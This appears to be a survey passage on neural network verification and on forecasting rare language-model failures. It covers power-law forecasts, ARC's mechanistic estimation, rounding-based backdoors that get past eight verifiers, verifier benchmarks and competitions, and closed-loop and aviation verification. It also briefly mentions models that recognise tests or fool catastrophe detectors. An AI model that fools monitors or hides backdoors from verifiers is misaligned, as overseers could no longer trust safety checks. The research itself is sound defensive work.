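A developer who can run only a few thousand test prompts may want to know how badly the model will behave on the worst of a million real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, first estimates the probability that the model shows the behaviour in question on each test prompt. It then assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts.

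Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Under the power law, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the predicted probability is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing would then occur about one time in ten on the worst of 100,000 prompts in deployment.

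In practice, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, where each score is a transformed probability, so chance differences between test sets can change the forecast, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method also fails if real users send a kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the ten highest scores contain no information about such prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the per-prompt probabilities with less compute. It steers a model towards harmful answers by altering its activations, samples from the steered version and reweights the results. If a share F of prompts has a risk no higher than some threshold, the probability that n new prompts include at least one above the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. For F = 99.9% and 1,000 prompts, that is 63%.

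The paper tests its forecasts on 7,725 prompts, and reports that 30% of them can be used to predict the risk in the other 70%. This test is fairly easy, because all the prompts are paraphrases of 309 queries and the second set is little more than twice as large as the first. Forecasting from thousands of test prompts to a million real ones is a much larger extrapolation.

### Sampling a region or proving a share of it safe

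Conformal methods use samples to build a set that contains nearly all of a network's outputs. The verifier NNV offers them alongside its star sets. The user draws n inputs from a region, measures how far each output lies from a predicted value, and takes the largest distance as the margin. The probability that more than a fraction ε of the region's inputs have outputs beyond this margin is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

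This is the same formula as for n clean tests, so the 3/n bound applies to conformal methods too. They have the advantage of bounding the outputs themselves, for a network of any size and without assumptions about its internals. But like other statistical guarantees, they offer little protection against an adversary, who might easily find counterexamples that occupy only a billionth of the region. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem only by replacing the network with a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the input.

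Sound probabilistic verification proves a bound on the share of an input region where a property fails, rather than estimating that share. For example, the earlier network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 uniform between −1 and 1, does not always satisfy y < 1.5, so the question is how often it fails to.

- For x1 ≤ 0, the linear upper bound is (2·x1 + 4)/3, which never exceeds 1.34. This half of the square is safe.
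- For x1 ≥ 0, the bound is 4(x1 + 1)/3, which stays below 1.5 as long as x1 < 0.125.
- ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y ≥ 2·x1, and every input with x1 ≥ 0.75 fails.

Together, these bounds prove that the failure rate lies between 12.5% and 43.75%. The true rate is about 14.1%, and further splitting would bring the bounds closer to it. BEAVER, described earlier, applies the same idea to a language model's possible responses.

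Such a bound holds with certainty for the stated distribution because it doesn't depend on random sampling. But low rates are hard to prove. For a rate of one in a million, a verifier has to prove the property on all but a millionth of the region, which is nearly as hard as proving it everywhere. The method also requires the probability of each piece of the region. That is easy to calculate for a box with a uniform distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of users' questions.

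### Estimating a rate from the weights

Some researchers hope to calculate failure rates from a network's internals, with few samples or none. One reason is that a capable model might recognise a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that a highly intelligent system "may not fall for our 'honey pots'".

Another reason is that estimating can be easier than searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that behaves like a random number. No feasible search can find an input with a given hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

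Their own method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, is a first step towards this. It records the model's activations for a set of inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations produce 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

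This can reveal a possible failure that none of the recorded inputs triggered. But uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, in which case some combinations could never occur. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens.

In 2025 ARC turned the comparison with sampling into a research goal. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, for every kind of network, some estimator can achieve the following in the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take:

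```
average of (estimate − true mean)²  ≤  ε² × average variance of the output
```

The right-hand side is the error that random sampling would have. The estimator also receives an "explanation" of the network, which may be as long as the weights and need not make sense to a person. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it is derived from the network's structure rather than by generalising from examples. ARC has no formal definition of this term.

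An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling would be of little use for rare failures. For a failure rate of one in a million, the squared error of sampling is about 10⁻⁶ divided by the number of samples. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², so it is at least as accurate as sampling with up to a million samples. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

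The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. They also track some higher-order statistics, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. For networks of width n and fixed depth, they prove that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly use ReLUs.

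On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The advantage was greater for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the same amount of computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. For example, the computation needed for 10,000 samples could be enough to estimate a rate of one in a million. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

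None of this works on trained networks yet. The method drops most of the higher-order statistics, which training can make important. By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but had not solved even that case. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection, including one with 432 parameters, would be "a major research breakthrough".

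Depth is a further obstacle. AIcrowd, which runs the estimation challenge with ARC, says that the 2026 methods "break down as the depth grows". The challenge asks for the average activations of random networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of the entries, suggests that sampling is still ahead on networks with 32 layers. One team entered both kinds of method, and its weight-based estimator had about eight times the squared error of sampling with evenly spread inputs. Adding a correction calculated partly from the weights reduced the error of the team's sampling entry by 17.6%. The digest is a weak source because it was written with a language model's help before the organisers had announced the final results. The challenge also doesn't test estimates of rare events, where ARC's method had its largest advantage.

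### What a calculated rate leaves uncertain

Calculating a failure rate without sampling does not prove it. Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, so the estimate for one particular network can be much further off. In exchange, the theorem avoids the worst-case error bounds that ruined the shortest compact proofs. Greater precision may not always be possible either. A comment on Eric's LessWrong version of the 2025 post (2025) points out that many of the series in such calculations never converge, which is a problem when the required error is small.

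The independence assumption raises the same worry here as in flight software. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates its approach with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it. But suppose one input in a billion triggers all three. The probability is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher, and 3 million samples would almost certainly miss it. ARC's answer is that the explanation has to use the network's structure to show that the conditions are independent. Butler and Finelli could not do the equivalent for flight software, because the errors they worried about came from programmers' minds. The main open question is whether anyone can find such explanations for large trained networks.

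*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that exploit the estimator's errors, so the plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate during training. The plan also needs a reliable definition of catastrophe, because a model that fools the program that detects catastrophes would get a low estimate.

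ARC also does not require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true, and relies on the explanation having been built alongside the training. Checking it could multiply the running time by the size of the network, and ARC does not expect that to be feasible. A developer who supervised the training might accept an unchecked explanation, but an outside regulator who doubts the developer would have little reason to. The regulator could, however, repeat a random test with fresh samples.

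## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A regulator can repeat a random test, and anyone can run a network on a reported counterexample. A reported proof is harder to check. The verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Even if it has none, its proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds almost every result.

### The network in the proof and the program that runs

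Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16 decimal digits. Just above 10^16 it can represent only even numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result:

```
(10^16 + 1) − 10^16  =  0
(10^16 − 10^16) + 1  =  1
```

In the first line, 10^16 + 1 has no exact representation and rounds back to 10^16. With real numbers, both lines would equal 1.

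A neural network mostly computes long sums. The order in which a computer adds their terms depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes at once. A GPU adds parts of a sum in parallel, so the order can even differ between two runs. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs from one setup or run to another. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the mathematical network and the running program the implementation gap.

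To allow for their own rounding, careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between the two. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds can miss the result of a program that adds in a different order. For example, a verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 10^16 − 10^16 from left to right never rounds and gets exactly 2. A program that starts with 10^16 loses both 1s to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the verifier's bounds.

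They used such sums to build backdoors into a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 98.11% of test images. They added a unit whose weights form one of these sums, and connected it so that an unusual result changes the network's answers. One version kept its 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a GPU with PyTorch, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

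Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed the backdoors that depend on precision. Of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, all eight caught the easiest, because even the usual order gives wide bounds for its sum. Only the last four verifiers caught a harder one, and none caught the hardest, which adds 512 ones to a very large number. None of the eight combinations of library, hardware and group size in the experiment triggered this hardest backdoor, so the failure to catch it is somewhat hypothetical, but a proof about the deployed network would have to cover every order that might occur.

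Szász and colleagues conclude that no verifier they know of is sound for deployed networks. They expect that a sound one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier copies exactly. They also suspect that finding the order of operations that gives the smallest result is NP-hard.

But a verifier might not need to find that order, because a standard bound on rounding error holds for every order. With n terms, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the hardest backdoor, this gives an error margin of about 1,000, wide enough to reveal the problem. For an ordinary sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the margin is about 0.006 in single precision. Such margins would accumulate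 from layer to layer and loosen the verifier's bounds, so fewer proofs would succeed.

How much rounding matters depends on who supplied the network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights near 10^16, so in an honestly trained network rounding should matter mainly for inputs where two classes have almost equal scores. Such inputs exist, and Szász and colleagues cite work that found failures just by changing the order of operations. A buyer who distrusts the supplier has more reason to worry, because the supplier can choose weights that make the effect of rounding as large as they like.

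### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

If only one verifier proves a property and nobody finds a counterexample, most benchmarks offer no way to tell whether the proof is right. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proving every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

The 2026 competition produced a similar puzzle. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth, proved all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. It received full points because no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties.

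Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, which tests verifiers for false proofs by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs with random labels. For half of the inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They attacked each network with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks missed. That left 206 properties known to be false, which they mixed with others that might be true so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

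α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. When they split on ReLUs, both tools "proved" all ten of the false properties for these two networks. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. It assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, and silently returned wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers have since fixed it.

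The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of 30 properties on three other networks, a tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspect that its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi caused the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither supports the transformers. No tool reported a false proof for the standard ReLU networks without average pooling. The errors therefore occurred in less common types of layer, where developers have had less chance to find them.

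The shared bug also shows that checking verifiers against each other can miss errors. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs, much as separately written versions of flight software can fail on the same input.

Troxell and colleagues built their test problems, called VeriStress-GT, the other way round, so that every property is true. One construction starts with a layer that computes

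```
t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)
```

for each input x. This equals t for every x between a and b. If the allowed inputs all lie in that range, the rest of the network always receives the same values, so its output cannot change, however large and complicated it is. Another construction computes the largest radius at which a network is robust and sets the perturbation radius just below it.

In a test of five verifiers on 225 such instances, Marabou wrongly reported a violation in five instances, NeuralSAT in two and nnenum in one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave no wrong answers but left 32 and 65 instances unsettled, respectively. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances. If a verifier accepts values that break a constraint very slightly, it can report a counterexample that lies just outside the allowed region. Some verifiers did this when the radius was 99.9% of the largest safe radius.

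Testing a verifier only on robust instances cannot reveal a false proof of robustness, because "robust" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof by also testing networks at radii just above the largest safe one. To prove robustness, a verifier must show that no other class can win. One verifier, which they do not name, checked the classes one after another but returned only the last result. If class 2 could win but class 3, the last, could not, it reported a proof. The error arose only in an optional mixed-integer step, and the developers have corrected it.

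Some of these labels are less certain than others. For 22 instances with polynomial units, Troxell and colleagues searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and treated the instance as robust if they found none, but the search could have missed one. The largest safe radius also comes from a mixed-integer solver with its own tolerances.

### What the competition counts as wrong

VNN-COMP 2026 penalised eight of its 13 tools for wrong answers in the regular track. The table shows the five with the most penalties.

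| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on the text classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the text classifiers, 8 on a version of SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the text classifiers, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted handwritten digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |

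SobolBox had two penalties, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none.

These counts combine two kinds of error with very different consequences. In a false proof, the verifier reports that an unsafe network is safe. When a counterexample is missing or invalid, the verifier may have detected the violation correctly and only made a formatting error. Ladner and colleagues list both under "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

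Agate is an early prototype, and most of its penalties are probably of the harmless kind, where a tool detects a violation but does not supply a valid counterexample. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples on any benchmark. On a set of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment, 17 properties are false and 45 are true. Agate received 17 penalties there and proved none of the true properties. If those penalties were for false proofs, Agate would have claimed proofs only for the false properties, which is unlikely. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, the totals on the text classifiers fit either explanation.

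α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on the version of SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. The same benchmark shows how such tests age. Few verifiers found the planted counterexamples in the original study. In 2026, on different networks, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples among 60 instances and Vibecheck found 39. Once a verifier can find the counterexample by searching, it may never start the proof that the benchmark was designed to test.

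Even a well-formed counterexample can be hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs broke the stated conditions by less than a small tolerance. But a property can hold under the original conditions and fail under slightly relaxed ones, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both would count as correct.

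The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on a counterexample's input. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore any output the tool reported. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise other tools.

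Under this rule, contradictory answers can still both score, but a tool that answers correctly no longer loses points because another answers wrongly. For example, the output y of the two-unit network from earlier never exceeds 2, so the property y < 2.00005 is true and a verifier that proves it gets full points. A tool that submits an input with y = 2 also gets full points, because 2 is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation. The organisers' own run also uses floating-point arithmetic. With the property y < 2, which fails only where y is exactly 2, one machine might compute 2 and another 1.9999999. Using the same software for every check makes the verdict repeatable but does not determine which value a deployed network would produce.

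### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead supply evidence for its proofs, as it does for violations when it supplies counterexamples. For branch and bound, this evidence can be the list of splits and a short calculation for each final case.

Take the property y < 2.5 for the same two-unit network. In the case where both units are active, a violation would have to satisfy

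```
y ≥ 2.5,    y = 2·x1,    x1 ≤ 1
```

Doubling the last condition and combining it with the others gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 are therefore a certificate for this case. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

An independent checker reads the network and the property, confirms that the splits cover every input, and rebuilds the conditions for each case. It then multiplies the conditions by the multipliers in the proof and adds them to check for a contradiction. The proof also relies on an interval [l, u] for each ReLU, and each interval the verifier tightened needs its own multipliers. The checker doesn't search or choose splits, so it can be a far smaller program than the verifier.

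Verifiers that run on GPUs already compute much of this evidence. β-CROWN tunes slopes and multipliers, and any values within the allowed ranges give a valid bound. A checker could therefore take the rounded values from the GPU and recompute the bound exactly. Rounding during the search could then make a certificate fail, but could not make a false property pass.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in 2022. On ACAS Xu, Marabou could produce the certificates in almost all cases with little extra computation. Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that such a system certifies only the verifier it was built for. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer therefore propose a format based on the tree of active and inactive units, which different branch-and-bound verifiers can share.

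Large searches produce large certificates. If a search ends in a million cases and each needs 1,000 eight-byte multipliers, the certificate takes up 8 GB. Storing only the splits would take far less space, but the checker would have to find the multipliers itself, typically by solving a linear program for each case. Checking can also take longer than the search, even though it is simpler, if the search runs on a GPU and the checker does not. On the neural-controller benchmark described earlier, α,β-CROWN with clipping went through 5.3 million cases in 84 seconds. Checking them one after another would take about an hour and a half, even at a millisecond per case.

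The checker is also a program and may have bugs or rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues addressed this by writing a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a theorem prover. Imandra can calculate with exact numbers and lets users prove statements about the checker's own code. Exact arithmetic is slower, but it prevents rounding errors from causing false proofs.

Certificates would have caught some of the bugs described above. The verifier that returned only the result for the last class would have had no evidence for the other classes, so a checker would have rejected its proof. A checker would have rejected the bounds produced by the pooling bug if it built its conditions directly from the network file, but accepted them if it reused the faulty library. Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network computed with real numbers, so it wouldn't rule out any of the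 backdoors based on rounding.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. Without them, the competition can refute a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance.

### Verifying the code itself

The most direct way to close the implementation gap is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Engineers use general tools for this to find bugs in software such as device drivers. These tools treat a network as ordinary code and the property as an assertion that must hold whenever the program reaches it.

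Rounding can break a property even in a single line of code. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.0000029. A proof over the real numbers that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the 32-bit code.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs, each with a known right answer. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For functions of one 32-bit number, the researchers could find the answer by trying all 4.3 billion or so inputs. They built many of the larger programs so that the answer follows from the design.

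On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the other 86%. So roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The leading neural network verifiers have a far better record, although on a different and in some ways easier problem. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The largest network in the collection has about 13 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but only about a thousandth as many as VGG-16.

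Part of the difficulty is that C programs take functions such as tanh from a standard library whose exact results vary between systems. Manino and colleagues found that supplying the code for these functions along with the networks barely helped. They also found that the tools improve when their developers have suitable tests. After the first version of the benchmark was released, most tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023. The second version became part of the main software verification competition in 2026 and has had a more modest effect so far.

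This approach also needs a program with a definite order of operations. The C code for a small network in an aircraft controller can specify one, if the compiler preserves it. A large network on a GPU usually has no single order to verify, because the library sets the order at run time.

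## Do the properties that can be proved matter in practice?

Most of the proofs described so far are of local robustness, so they cover only small changes to the pixels of a test image. They don't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign to make a car misread it, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. Ordinary use also produces changes that are too large. If a camera moves so that an edge between black and white shifts by one pixel, the values along that edge change by 255 steps, while the proofs allow changes of only 2 or 8.

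The usual reply is that local robustness is a minimum requirement, because if imperceptible changes can alter a network's output, we have little reason to trust it under larger ones. That is reasonable where an adversary might choose the input. Without an adversary, the requirement may be too strict, because the failing inputs could be so rare that no camera ever produces one. A network that meets the requirement could also still misclassify every sign with a sticker on it, because the requirement covers only small changes.

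Researchers also use these small regions for lack of a better description of the inputs that matter. A network only has to behave well on the inputs it will receive in operation, known as the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications approximate it with a small region around each known example.

### Properties closer to real use

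Some realistic changes are large but simple to describe. For example, a change in lighting might add the same amount b to every colour value, with b between −0.1 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value can change by up to 25 steps of 1/255, about three times the larger of the two usual radii. But a verifier can add a layer in front of the network that computes the image from b, so that b becomes the only input. The verifier can then split the range of b into small intervals and check each one, which would be impractical with 3,072 separate input values.

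Camera motion works in the same way, with an angle or a position in place of b, but pixels are harder to bound when an angle changes because they depend on it in a more complicated way. For changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as fog, researchers can use a generative model g, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. They then try to prove that the classifier answers correctly on g(z) for every z in some box. The proof covers only images that g can produce, so its relevance depends on how realistic those images are.

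Other properties, which Cordeiro and colleagues call hyperproperties, compare several runs of a network. One example is global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to get similar outputs, even if neither is near a test image. A classifier can't satisfy this everywhere, because two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes get different answers. A more recent version therefore allows different answers close to the boundary, where the network has low confidence.

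### What VNN-LIB 2.0 allows

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, engineers had to merge two networks into a single file to compare them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product, and that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. Version 1.0 also had no exact grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it.

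Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. Suppose a network computes a braking force from a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, and should never brake less at a higher speed. Without the version line and the input ranges, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
   (declare-input  X float32 [2])
   (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
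(declare-network f2
   (equal-to f)
   (declare-input  V float32 [2])
   (declare-output W float32 [1]))

(assert (<  X[0] V[0]))      ; the second run has a higher speed
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))      ; and the same distance
(assert (>  Y[0] W[0]))      ; but brakes less
```

The query describes a violation, so the property is true if no pair of inputs satisfies all three assertions. The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same network file. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing its weights with fewer bits). Queries can also constrain values inside a network, which version 1.0 did not allow.

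Each declaration states a number format, here 32-bit floating point, so an engineer can ask for a proof about rounded arithmetic instead of real numbers. The language does not yet convert between formats, so a query can compare two outputs only if both use the same format. Roy and colleagues also define the exact mathematical meaning of each query, and have formalised the definition in Agda, a proof assistant. But that definition depends on what the network file means, and ONNX, the usual file format, has no formal semantics. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 and had not announced a release date by 2026.

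Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification, although tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support. The organisers aim to use only the new version next year.

A more expressive specification language helps engineers who already know what to require. They still have to translate each requirement into the numbers the network uses, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. For example, a network may receive distances rescaled to lie around zero. If engineers converted 1,500 feet to that scale incorrectly, the proof would be valid but would apply to a different distance. Vehicle, a higher-level specification language, can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger system that contains it.

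### When the network steers a physical system

An aircraft controller can give reasonable advice at every moment and still lead to a collision, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the next one applies. Closed-loop verification therefore combines the network with equations for the physical system (the plant). It starts from a set of possible states, such as positions and speeds, and bounds the network's commands over that set. It then computes a set containing every state the plant could reach under those commands by the next control step, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered.

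The errors accumulate from step to step. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. Every step then halves x, so a state between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But if a verifier bounds x and u separately, it adds the interval [−1, 1] for x to [−0.5, 0.5] for u and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. After ten steps its interval is about [−58, 58]. Closed-loop verifiers avoid much of this growth by using sets that preserve the relationship between x and u. One kind, the Taylor model, describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error.

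A step-by-step proof also covers only a limited time. A Lyapunov function extends the proof to all future steps. It is a function V that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. In the example, V = x² works because each step turns x² into x²/4. Proving this for a single step from any state is enough to show that x converges to zero. A barrier certificate proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B that is at most zero on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones, and the verifier proves that no step leads from B ≤ 0 to B > 0.

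Both methods reduce a claim about unlimited time to a condition on a single step, which an ordinary network verifier can check. The controller-stability problems described earlier take this form. The hard part is finding V or B. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V or B, and the verifier must then bound both networks together.

### What closed-loop verifiers can do

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several instances. The systems' states range from two values, for a pendulum, to 12, for an airplane and a quadrotor. No controller has more than a thousand neurons. The competition does not rank the tools, and each tool attempted a different selection of instances.

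| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these results need qualification. immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses slightly different systems. The report credits immrax with two violations, but its text describes one of them as a proof. CORA's proof for a pole balanced on a cart covers a starting set with 40% of the required width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the required volume.

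Dimension is only part of what makes these problems hard. CORA proved in 33 seconds of computing that the 12-dimensional quadrotor reaches its target height. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. But nobody has fully solved a spacecraft-docking problem with only four dimensions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its safety condition, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of two squares, so both are nonlinear functions of the state. The pole on the cart also has four dimensions, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds, so errors can build up over many steps.

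How a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. A navigation benchmark compares two controllers with the same structure, one trained in the standard way and the other on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

The collision-avoidance benchmark, a vertical counterpart to ACAS Xu, shows how hard it is to state the right requirement. An aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below it and must not come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude during the next ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system meets this requirement at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but violates it at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always accelerates towards the intruder, the system meets the requirement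 only at 19.5 feet per second.

The official requirement covers every sequence of permitted accelerations, but the tools checked only these two fixed strategies, so their proofs don't show that the requirement is met. The requirement may also be too strict, because it concerns only altitude. After ten seconds the aircraft would still be about 15 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so a reported violation is not necessarily a near-collision.

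The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks, and the returning tools settled essentially the same instances as before. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

### What aviation asks for

The benchmark controllers receive the exact state of a plant with known equations, whereas a real aircraft relies on sensors, flies in changing weather and must satisfy a regulator. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *ForMuLA*, on what formal methods could contribute to certification. Their case study was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Useful properties for such a network include local robustness and monotonicity (a reading that indicates more wear should not raise the estimate). The report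 describes formal methods as a source of evidence about a network's stability and robustness, alongside testing.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning requires much more than that. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the network performs well beyond its training data. Formal methods are one possible way to supply some of this evidence, but the guidance does not require them. A robustness proof could therefore help an applicant with one part of the case, but it couldn't show that the applicant had thought of all the relevant operating conditions. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have also worked on a joint standard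 for machine learning in aircraft.

Even that one part can be too hard for a team that doesn't specialise in verification tools. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to build a provably robust network for a small robotic car on a track of Lego plates. The network estimates the position of the track's centre from a camera image. They collected 385 images, reduced them to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels to make verification easier, and trained a network with 234,136 parameters.

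Bukhari and colleagues wanted to prove that small changes to an image move the network's position estimate only slightly. For changes of up to 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, the verifier NNV could guarantee only that the estimated horizontal position lies between 9 and 107 on an image 112 pixels wide. For changes of up to 0.01, its bounds spanned the whole image. They took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but loose bounds would produce the same numbers even if the network were stable.

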